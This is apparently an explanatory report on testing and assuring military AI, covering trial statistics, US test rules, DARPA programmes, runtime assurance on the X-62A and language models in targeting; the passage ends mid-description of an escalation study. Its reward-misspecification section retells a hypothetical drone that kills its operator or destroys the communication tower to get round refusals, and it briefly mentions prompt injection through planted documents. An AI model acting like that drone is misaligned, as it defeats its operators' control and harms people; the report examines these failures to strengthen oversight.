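Suppose the truck completes a million simulated trips without a failure, and engineers repeat 300 of them on a real range with the same outcome each time. The million runs show that the simulated failure rate is negligible, but the 300 comparisons show only that simulation and reality disagree less than about 1% of the time. Engineers can therefore defend only a claim that the real failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To support a lower figure, they need more live comparisons or a physical argument that the simulator is accurate where it matters. They can make that argument fairly well for braking distance, but less well for how dust appears on camera or how an enemy behaves.

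Testers also need fewer trials if they concentrate on hard cases. Suppose a patrol boat spends 1% of its hours in crowded water and leaves its assigned area only there. After 300 hours in crowded water without a failure, testers can say that the boat fails there less than 1% of the time, or less than 1 in 10,000 over all its hours. Ordinary sampling would take 30,000 hours to show this. The saving depends on both assumptions. If the fishing season raises the share of crowded hours to 20%, the limit becomes 1 in 500. If the boat also fails in some open-water condition that nobody thought difficult, the testers won't see it.

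Another method, combinatorial testing, covers combinations of conditions systematically. Ten conditions with four values each, such as four kinds of weather and four kinds of road, have more than a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. This finds faults efficiently but doesn't yield a failure rate, because the testers pick the cases without regard to how often each occurs.

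Bayes' rule lets testers count earlier evidence. They start with a probability for each possible failure rate, multiply it by the chance of the observed results at that rate, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If the earlier evidence is worth 2,000 clean trials, about 1,000 more are enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the developer has since retrained the model, the tester may count the old trials at only half weight, and would then need about 2,000 new trials instead of 1,000. Testers have to justify the weight they choose, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine it.

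*Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) shows why the starting probabilities matter for language models. The researchers gathered data on how ordinary code and "prompt programs", in which a language model carries out written instructions, typically perform across a varied set of tasks. They found that a few passed tests can certify ordinary code but leave a prompt program's performance uncertain.

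An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose half the programs written for a job are always right and the other half are right 50% of the time. A program that passes five tests then has a 97% chance of being always right. If instead every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, five passes give only a 26% chance that the rate is above 95%. The researchers propose building the starting probabilities from similar tasks and prompts in an existing collection. For a military task, it would be difficult to find any that are similar enough.

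Monitoring after fielding provides many trials in real conditions, but the system is already in use when failures occur. If a fleet of trucks were at the limit of one collision in 10 million km, engineers could learn its failure rate only from collisions with people. The records may also be poor, because nobody may find out after a strike that the vehicle it hit belonged to a farmer. Watching incoming data for distribution shift, or drift, may warn engineers before errors accumulate, but it won't detect a decoy that looks exactly like a familiar target.

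### What American testers must do and report

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, contains the main binding rules for operational tests of military AI. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems and focuses on supervised learning, where such testing is most mature. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it does not yet cover the language models that now advise staff or machines that learned to steer by reinforcement learning.

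The manual's rules on data address the problem of developers tuning a model to the test. Developers use training data to set the weights and validation data to adjust the learning process. They share an ordinary test set with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. An independent test set stays hidden from the developers and shares no items with the other three sets. It must represent operational conditions, allow for erroneous inputs, and contain examples unlike the training data. The manual allows but doesn't require testers to build up this set over time so that it covers the relevant conditions "with statistical significance".

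Several other rules correspond to the weak points in the arithmetic:

- Testers must state when, how and how often developers train the model, and what retesting each change requires. The manual warns that repeated training runs on the same data can produce different models.
- The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding.
- Anyone using simulation to supplement live data must validate it, with particular attention to how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings.
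- Testers must support monitoring of the fielded system, detect drift in good time, and help provide ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version.

The test strategy must include a "model card" that describes the model's abilities, limits and measured performance, and a "data card" that describes where the model's data came from and how developers used them. It must also give measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of the model's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that it detects). During the tests, officials must document unexpected outcomes, define the full range of operating conditions, and justify their conclusions about performance across that range.

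Under the AI manual, the final report follows the general rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) and a related manual. Testers evaluate whether the system is effective in its mission, suitable for ordinary use, able to survive attack and, for a weapon, lethal enough. The AI manual sets no minimum number of trials and no confidence level, so a programme could follow every rule on data and documents and still run too few trials to support its claimed failure rate.

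CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, points out that technical measures may not track operational performance directly. A recogniser with 99% accuracy, for instance, is little help if it misses the one launcher that matters. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that common AI evaluations often rest on unstated assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty adequately, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. An evaluator who reports "no failures in 300 trials" could add, without further testing, that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

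The Department of Defense relies on guidebooks for the earlier tests that shape a design. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) appeared in February, and it completed a companion volume on autonomous systems that September (Department of Defense, 2025). Programmes are generally free to ignore such guidance, as GAO noted when it chose to examine policies instead.

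### Gaps in weapons testing policy

In December 2025 GAO reported on whether the military's testing policies matched the practices of leading companies. It looked for involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using digital twins (virtual copies of a product) and getting continuing feedback from users. The policies for software and urgent purchases partly reflected these practices, but those for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. GAO found no evidence that the eight programmes it reviewed had applied the practices.

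GAO examined weapons in general and focused mainly on speed, but some of its findings apply directly to AI. The Department's test policies don't establish whether testers get access to digital twins, which they need to check a developer's simulation or run their own. Air Force officials had trouble getting timely data on the T-7A training jet, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had traditionally withheld findings until someone signed the final report. If an AI model changes monthly, such a report could describe a version that no longer exists.

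*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that the separation between developers and government testers also makes many of the test methods devised by AI researchers inadequate for military programmes. The 2024 manual is meant to reduce this problem by having contracts give testers access to the model, its training data and the training method. That works only if testers join the programme before the contract is signed, which is the kind of early involvement GAO found missing from policy for the most expensive weapons.

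GAO made 13 recommendations. The Department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have had the Navy include agreements for continuing user feedback in its test plans. A November 2025 memorandum then ordered changes to the whole acquisition system, including less test oversight, but it came too late for GAO to assess the changes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that earlier staff losses had reduced the operational test office's capacity for oversight. By July 2026 the Department had not fully implemented GAO's recommendations on testing and related policies, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), and few programmes had digital twins that fully met the leading practices.

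### The search for mathematical guarantees

Engineers would need fewer trials if they could prove how a model will perform on untested inputs. DARPA is funding an attempt to do this, called AI Quantified (AIQ). The programme's manager, Shafto, writes in *Combining theory and benchmarks* that current evaluation is almost entirely empirical, with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". The programme's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, explains that evaluators give AI systems quizzes like those for people, but have no grounds to expect the same answer if they reword a question even slightly.

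The programme's hypothesis is that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system will do and when. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the call for proposals, divides the work into three levels. For specific problems, researchers predict a model's results on held-back test items. For classes of problems, they predict performance across a whole ability, such as logical reasoning. For "natural classes", they work backwards from a class of problems to the model design that will handle it best. DARPA planned two 18-month phases, with model design in the second.

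One group of teams develops the theories, and another tests them on openly available models such as Llama. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced that the company had won a $3.7 million testing contract. Kitware's toolkit, MAGNET, compares the theorists' predictions with full-scale models' results, including on difficult problems outside the usual data. An "evaluation card" records each claim and its conditions in advance, so nobody can reinterpret the claim after seeing the results.

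For specific problems, the target is a prediction within 5% of the test result. This would be useful for choosing between models, but it is far too coarse for the failure rates in the table above. If a theory predicts 98% accuracy and meets the target, the true figure could be from about 93% to 100%, so the failure rate could be between zero and about 1 in 15.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) proved limits on the gap between a language model's error on its training text and its error on new text of the same kind. These limits become tighter as models grow. But they apply to the average error in predicting the next piece of text, so they can't rule out a rare but disastrous mistake in a supply plan.

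*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) contains a stronger result for transformers, the design behind most language models. If two transformers of fixed numerical precision agree on every input up to a certain length, they agree on inputs of any length. In principle, a finite test could therefore establish correct behaviour on all inputs, provided that a transformer can express the target behaviour and the tester checks every input up to that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are 125 trillion possible inputs of three pieces.

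AIQ has produced little public evidence so far. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) describes a July workshop with more than 100 papers. Shafto presented work there on using AI to translate the programme's theories into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Kitware reported no scores against the 5% target. A Lean proof establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so a programme relying on one would still need field trials to check whether those assumptions hold where the system will operate.

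## Unexpected behaviour in autonomous machines

A machine that has passed its tests can still behave unexpectedly, even when no enemy is trying to deceive it. Conditions in use may differ from those in training. The model's confidence scores may be higher than its accuracy justifies. Its developers may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, or the machine may work well alone but badly alongside other machines. These problems have different remedies, so the people running a programme need to identify which one they have.

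### Unfamiliar conditions

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a clear case of distribution shift. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, an experimental targeting AI first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the AI was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" and blamed the training data. He did not say how many images it was tested on. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, his account does not show which change reduced accuracy most.

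Armed forces can't always fix this by collecting more data. A driverless car company can film more pedestrians, but a military may have plenty of overhead images of foreign missiles and hardly any from other angles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images, though these add a new difference between the training data and real conditions of use.

A fielded system later showed the same weakness as Simpson's early experimental recogniser. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60% overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. A 2026 Air Force Times article still relied on those figures, which may understate what the current version can do. In the same article, Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, said that automatic targeting catches less than half of the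 targets because they are camouflaged. This is a practitioner's estimate from recent combat, not a controlled measurement. His company and the other Ukrainian firms in the article leave the final decision to strike to a person. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, likewise found that drone autonomy was improving but still required significant pilot involvement.

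Distribution shift also affects control. A simulation used to train a drone's flight program may leave out the drag of a bulky payload or the gusts behind a ridge. Control errors can also compound. A wrong steering command can tilt the drone into a position that never occurred in training, where the next command is more likely to be wrong as well. In image recognition, by contrast, misreading one picture does not affect how the program reads the next.

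Suppose a program makes an error on average once in 10,000 steps and flies for 1,000 steps. It will average 0.1 bad steps per flight if it recovers immediately from each error, and about 48 if it never recovers. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory therefore called it critical to fly programs trained in simulation, to find out how the simulator differs from real flight.

### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

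Simpson worried more about the recogniser's confidence than about its low accuracy. It reported 90% confidence but was right about a quarter of the time, which he called "confidently wrong".

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For every level of confidence c,

P(label is correct, given confidence c) = c

If a recogniser is calibrated, about 90 of every 100 labels it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. The invented figures below show how a recogniser can be calibrated with one sensor and badly miscalibrated with another. The averages for the new sensor match Simpson's.

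| Confidence | Detections with each sensor | Correct with familiar sensor | Correct with new sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 168 |
| 85% | 300 | 255 | 66 |
| 75% | 100 | 75 | 16 |
| Average 90% | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 250 (25%) |

Engineers often summarise calibration by averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across all rows, weighted by the number of detections in each. This average is zero for the familiar sensor and 65 percentage points for the new one. An operator who ignored every detection below 80% confidence would gain almost nothing with the new sensor, because only 234 of the 900 remaining detections (26%) would be correct.

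The problem arises from how a typical recogniser calculates confidence. It gives each possible label a raw score, z, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

confidence in a label = e^(its z) / (sum of e^z over all labels)

If the model's only labels are "launcher" and "truck", it has to divide 100% confidence between them even when the picture shows a water tank. A lead of 2.2 in the raw scores is enough to produce 90% confidence. The formula that converts scores to confidence does not measure how closely the picture resembles the training data.

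Engineers can reduce overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by a number greater than one, which lowers the confidence without changing the model's choice of label. To find the right number, they need labelled pictures from the new conditions, which they often lack. Calibration also doesn't make a model accurate. A recogniser that reported 25% confidence and was right 25% of the time would be well calibrated but usually wrong, though its operator would know not to rely on it.

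### Objectives that leave something out

Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour raises the score, including behaviour that the developers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. The best-known military example is a simulation that never took place, which Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in 2023. In his account, a simulated drone had learned to prefer destroying surface-to-air missiles, and it attacked its operator when the operator refused permission for a strike. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

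The War Zone reported that Hamilton later told the society he "mis-spoke". The story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation. PolitiFact quotes him as saying that nobody would need to run one to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

The story therefore provides no evidence about how trained drones behave, but arithmetic shows why the drone's objective is bad. If the drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator forbids attacks on four of the ten sites, it earns 60 points by obeying and 100 by killing the operator and then destroying every site. A penalty of 1,000 points for killing the operator makes that option unattractive, but the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the communications tower and then every site.

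The developers could also award points for obeying a refusal. At 10 points per refusal, an obedient drone would score 100, the same as one that destroyed the tower. At 15 points, it would score 120 and obedience would be the better choice, but a drone that proposed ten targets its operator was sure to refuse would score 150. The developers have to anticipate how each correction changes which behaviour scores best.

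Training would produce these strategies only if the simulation allowed the drone to attack the operator or the tower, and the drone happened to do so. Keeping permission out of the score is a more dependable remedy. A separate component can block any weapon release that lacks a valid authorisation, regardless of what the program has learned. It must also block release when the radio link is lost, since otherwise destroying the tower would still work.

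### Machines that work alone but not together

Two drones from different makers could collide even if each one's avoidance rule works against an aircraft that holds its course. If they approach head-on, with one flying north and always dodging to its right, and the other flying south and always dodging to its left, both turn east and stay on a collision course. Testing each drone against a target flying straight would not reveal the fault.

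Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners coordinates by exchanging signals, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. A military can require its suppliers to use a common protocol, but it can't require the enemy to use it. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of machine types. Ten types form 45 pairs and 100 types form 4,950, not counting groups of three or more.

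Evidence from live flights is only starting to build up. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI program was flying a modified standard F-16, with a pilot aboard who could switch between human and AI control. Under its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, DARPA plans to use a group of these aircraft to test several AI programs in live flight and then move on to operations with several aircraft at once.

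### How runtime assurance works

Each of these problems can lead to a dangerous command, and runtime assurance is meant to stop that command without identifying its cause. The F-16 already has a simple version, an automatic ground-collision system that monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. If the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that hitting the ground has been the leading cause of deaths in F-16s.

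With an AI controller, the following steps repeat many times a second:

1. The AI reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. A monitor uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to predict where the command would lead, and whether a prepared backup manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there.
3. If the backup would still work, the monitor lets the AI's command through.
4. If not, a simpler, verified controller takes over and flies the backup manoeuvre until it is safe to return control to the AI.

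The prediction in the second step is essential because an aircraft that has already reached its limit may be unable to stop there. Suppose the limit is 300 metres above the ground and the aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second. The backup manoeuvre takes half a second to begin and then reduces the rate of descent by 20 metres per second every second. Before levelling out, the aircraft loses

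100 × 0.5 + 100² / (2 × 20) = 50 + 250 = 300 metres

The monitor therefore has to act while the aircraft is still at least 600 metres up.

Singletary and colleagues generalise this calculation. They use a function h that is positive inside the limit and negative outside it, such as altitude minus 300 metres. A second function, h_b, is positive only in states that the backup controller can maintain safely for as long as necessary, such as level flight. The monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre for a fixed time and calculates

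safety margin = the smaller of (lowest h along the backup path) and (h_b at the end of the path)

If the margin is zero or more, the backup controller can keep the aircraft within the limit indefinitely. The researchers base this on a theorem that assumes the mathematical model describes the aircraft correctly.

Their system, Guardrails, doesn't switch abruptly between controllers. It blends the two commands:

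command sent = (1 − λ) × proposed command + λ × backup command

The value of λ is 0 when the aircraft is well inside its limits and rises towards 1 as the margin shrinks. A pilot or an AI can therefore fly close to a limit while keeping partial control.

The researchers worked with the Air Force Test Pilot School to test Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and try out new controllers. A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration, the permitted area and combinations of these. The pilot tried to break the limits, and Guardrails stopped every attempt. The test was demanding, but it didn't involve an AI controller. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew the X-62A under runtime assurance, but only in simulation. The researchers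 had to tune the safety controller's parameters before it prevented every violation.

### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's sensors and mathematical model. If the altimeter in the example reads 100 metres too high, the monitor takes over at a true height of 500 metres and the aircraft descends to 200, well below the limit. Battle damage can make the model wrong. If it reduces the pull-up from 20 to 12.5 metres per second every second, the aircraft loses 450 metres instead of 300 and levels out at 150. Engineers can allow for errors of a known size by making the monitor intervene earlier, but this prevents the AI from using some safe manoeuvres.

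Runtime assurance also works best for limits that ordinary instruments can measure, such as altitude. To enforce a rule such as "do not hit a person", the monitor has to detect people, so it may need a recogniser with the same weaknesses as the one it is meant to check. An independent laser sensor that triggers braking for any obstacle avoids this problem, but it also makes the vehicle stop for bushes. No comparably simple measurement exists for a rule such as "attack only enemy vehicles".

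In combat there may be no safe fallback. Level flight is a sensible fallback over a Californian test range, but within reach of enemy missiles it makes the aircraft an easy target. A truck that stops in an ambush endangers its cargo and blocks the road for the vehicles behind it. Limits can also conflict, for example when a drone can only escape a missile by diving below its minimum altitude. Someone has to decide beforehand which limit the system will stop enforcing, and the proof then covers only the remaining limits.

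### What the X-62A flights tested

The X-62A was also the first fighter that the Air Force and DARPA let machine-learning programs fly. Their Air Combat Evolution project made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). In the final month, the aircraft fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. It came within 2,000 feet of the F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. If that was the closing speed, the two aircraft would have covered the gap in 1.1 seconds.

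Two safety pilots were aboard, but one second is too short for a person to notice and correct a fault. The aircraft also has automatic safety trips that disconnect an experimental controller when it exceeds set limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned formation-flying test, treats these trips as a second layer of runtime assurance. The first layer supervises the neural network directly, and a safety pilot is ready to take over at any time.

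DARPA stated that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024). However, engineers retrained the AI every day, and Edwards Air Force Base counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the 21 flights, so this record is weak evidence of any one version's reliability. Even if the flights had been independent trials of one unchanging system, the record would rule out only a violation rate above about 13% per flight.

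The flights are better evidence for using a protective layer that stays the same while the AI changes. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the safety trips let engineers update a program and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. Retraining the AI resets its count of failure-free trials, but engineers can keep gathering evidence about a trip system that hasn't changed.

Early dogfights were also far easier than war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A did not combine AI control with real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, the Air Force addressed the first of these gaps when AI programs used data from an infrared pod to carry out 27 intercepts on eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 training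 jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Even if no attempt failed, 27 successes would rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 10, and only against similar targets.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that checks altitude won't detect that a camera is showing the AI something new. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, scheduled for 2018 to 2022, tried to detect such changes while a machine was operating. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), the programme manager's briefing for bidders, cites an estimate that proving a driverless car safe by driving alone would take 11 billion miles and 500 years. As illustrative targets, Neema proposed cutting the usual 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials by a factor of 1,000 and limiting the monitors' use of computing resources to 10%. The cut would leave 10 to 100 trials. Even 100 trials without a failure support only a claim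 that the failure rate is below about 3%, so proofs, simulation and monitoring would have to supply the rest of the evidence.

One common kind of detector compares the numbers that a network produces internally for a new picture with those it produced for the training pictures. If the distance between them exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. It can raise a false alarm on a familiar picture or miss an unfamiliar one. A lower threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a developer who reports only one error rate can make almost any detector look good.

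Even a detector with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can be hard to use. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar pictures and raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. If a truck's camera takes ten pictures a second, the detector produces about six false alarms a minute. If one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about 9% of the alarms are real. Requiring several alarms in a row helps less than it might seem, because errors on consecutive pictures are correlated.

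DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes results from the first 18 months. On a small Boeing test aircraft, the monitoring software detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its image, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal describes a related demonstration in which Collins Aerospace put a simulated defect into the network that steers the aircraft, and a monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

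Another team, from HRL Laboratories, worked with the Army on a small off-road vehicle. The team used computer-checked proofs for parts of the system and a monitor that measured how far the real vehicle departed from the mathematical model behind the proofs. The monitor addresses a weak point of runtime assurance, because a growing departure is a sign that the proofs may no longer apply.

DARPA reported successes but gave no rate of false alarms or misses for any of these machines. The demonstrations show that the methods can work on real vehicles, but a programme manager couldn't use them to estimate how often a detector would fail. Neema said at the time that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology, including covering more hazards and coping better with changes in the environment.

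### Giving the model knowledge it can check against

Stopping is a good response on a taxiway, but a machine that stops whenever it meets something new will complete few missions. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), DARPA's call for proposals for a successor programme, accepts that runtime assurance keeps a system safe but warns that frequent fallback "compromises the ability to accomplish the mission". It attributes the fallback to models that cope badly with new situations and that engineers could do little to improve except by retraining.

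ANSR combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, meaning explicit rules, maps and physical laws that people can read and software can analyse. For example, if a network detects a car ten metres above the road, a rule can reject the result without training pictures of that mistake. DARPA's chosen test problem is a drone that surveys a crowded city without help and distinguishes friendly, hostile and neutral people. The drone is also meant to carry a payload for acting on what it finds, with a human supervising the payload's use.

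DARPA planned three phases totalling 48 months, from simulation to a live exercise. A red team changes the scenes, for example by varying the kinds of people and vehicles and how they move. The target is to lose less than 5% of performance under these changes. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as the evaluator. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024) describes a simulator, built by Microsoft and the research company STR, that the teams used for an interim evaluation.

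In *NEUSIS*, Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024), an ANSR team, tested a search drone of the same name in that simulator. The drone had five minutes to find particular cars, such as a red sedan, in a neighbourhood 500 metres square. Night, fog, snow or similar cars parked outside the search areas could make the search harder. A find counted if the drone reported the car within five metres of its true position.

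NEUSIS found 62% of the cars, compared with 30% for a baseline that combined an existing recogniser with an existing route planner. The researchers also replaced the baseline's parts one at a time:

| Version | Cars found |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% |
| New planner only | 32% |
| New recognition only | 36% |
| New recognition and world model | 36% |
| New planner and recognition | 40% |
| New planner, recognition and world model | 62% |

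The world model stores what the drone knows about its surroundings. It combines repeated sightings of the same car and discards impossible sightings, such as a car inside a wall. It added almost nothing with the old planner but 22 percentage points with the new one, so the improvement came from combining the two.

The experiment supports the idea behind ANSR, but the drone had an important advantage because its world model started with a correct map of the walls, trees and roads. In a bombarded city the walls may have moved, and a rule based on the old map could reject a correct sighting. The experiment also doesn't show whether NEUSIS would meet the 5% target, because it measured improvement over a baseline rather than the loss of performance when a red team changes the scene.

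Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) lists $46.6 million in funding for ANSR from fiscal year 2023 to 2026. Annual funding falls from $19 million to $4 million in the last year, partly because of a budget reorganisation. The report's analyst thinks another reason is probably that the programme was close to completion. The final phase was to fly the drone over a real military site and collect feedback from soldiers. This live exercise could show how often the drone falls back when its map is out of date.

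## Errors in AI advice and the people who check it

Runtime assurance offers little protection when a language model summarises a file or proposes a target, so the main safeguard is the person who reads the output. The risk depends on how often the model is wrong and how many of its errors that person catches.

### How language models entered targeting

Project Maven started in 2017 because the US military was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. Its recognition software now feeds the Maven Smart System, which shows the detections on a map alongside other intelligence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how a user conducts a strike on screen. The user selects an object the software has marked with a yellow box, compares the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack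 and watches the result. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the system to draw on 179 data sources.

Maven greatly reduced the number of people needed for targeting. CSIS quotes an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

Language models came later. Palantir, the system's builder, announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Analysts can ask such a model questions in ordinary language, have it analyse documents they upload, and request possible courses of action. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said in Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) that image-recognition software in about 2019 could detect 20 people in a photograph.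 He said a language model can add that none of them were there yesterday and that they are standing next to a vehicle with a certain range, so it can almost write the first draft of an intelligence report.

An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that recognition software made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. Those figures don't measure whether the targets were correct.

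### What software and people did in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Israeli forces were also using Maven, according to Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

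Claude's own role is harder to establish. The Decoder relays a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports that Claude doesn't recommend targets directly but helps people use Maven's other models through a simpler interface. Both accounts could be right, but neither shows which component produced a given set of coordinates.

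Defense One, drawing on The Economist's Shashank Joshi, also describes the military's planning steps, which begin when a commander asks for options. The table compares what people do at each later stage with the help software reportedly gives.

| Stage | People's work | Reported help from software |
|---|---|---|
| Target lists and "no strike" lists | Intelligence staff build and maintain the records | Maven cross-references databases and detects objects in imagery |
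| Choice of weapon | A specialist matches weapons to targets | Maven proposes and ranks what is available |
| Legal advice | A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences | AI evaluates whether the targeting is legal |
| Plan and orders | Planning and operations staff write them | Language models suggest courses of action |
| Damage assessment | Analysts judge the result | Maven assesses the damage |

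The entry on legal advice rests on press reports that the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, has summarised.

Department policy still required people to select every target. It didn't specify how much checking they had to do, so an officer could comply by studying a file for a day or by approving a list in a minute. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said AI could do hours or days of planning work in seconds. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

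The number of models to check has also grown. In May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Department raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry complain that it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match.

### Invented facts and unstable answers

A language model writes by choosing one piece of a word at a time. It gives each candidate a raw score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities in the same way as a recogniser does. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters the choice:

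probability of a piece = e^(its z / T) / (sum of e^(z / T) over all pieces)

Suppose the advice depends on whether the next word is "strike" or "wait", and the model scores "strike" one point higher. At a temperature of 1, it writes "strike" 73% of the time, so two officers who ask the same question will get opposite advice in 39% of cases (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces that to 21%. At zero, the model always picks the word with the highest score, so its answers to the same question are mostly the same. But rewording the question changes the scores and can easily erase a one-point lead.

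In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth put five models through a simulated crisis between the United States and China, let them answer in free text, and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. Repeated runs produced substantially different advice. For most of the models, rewording a question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than random sampling did.

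Those models are now obsolete, but the 2026 study of "prompt programs" suggests that testers still face a similar problem.

Invented facts arise from the same process. The model produces a likely continuation of the text, and an imaginary bridge with a six-figure grid reference can be as likely as a real one. Kane and Chaudhry cite a test called HalluLens, in which models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions and invented details about nonexistent things up to 94% of the time.

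Those figures are a poor guide to military use in late 2026. HalluLens dates from April 2025 and included several small models. It also made the models answer from memory, whereas a staff tool can supply the relevant documents. No public data show how often the models on the Pentagon's classified networks invent facts in real staff work.

Giving a model documents doesn't remove every error. If a file is ten years out of date, the model can quote it accurately and still give wrong advice. An enemy may also have planted instructions in a document (prompt injection). A test that counted only invented facts would miss both problems.

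A buyer can turn some of these concerns into requirements. The buyer could require every coordinate in a draft to match one in a cited record, which a short conventional program can check. The buyer could also require that the recommendation change in at most 1% of rewordings. By the rule of three, 300 independently chosen rewordings without a change would support the conclusion that the model meets this limit. But a model that always recommended a strike would pass this test, so the buyer would also need to test whether the advice is right.

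### What crisis simulations have found

Researchers have also examined what models choose when nobody supervises them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model run eight imaginary nations. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation with five models and three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

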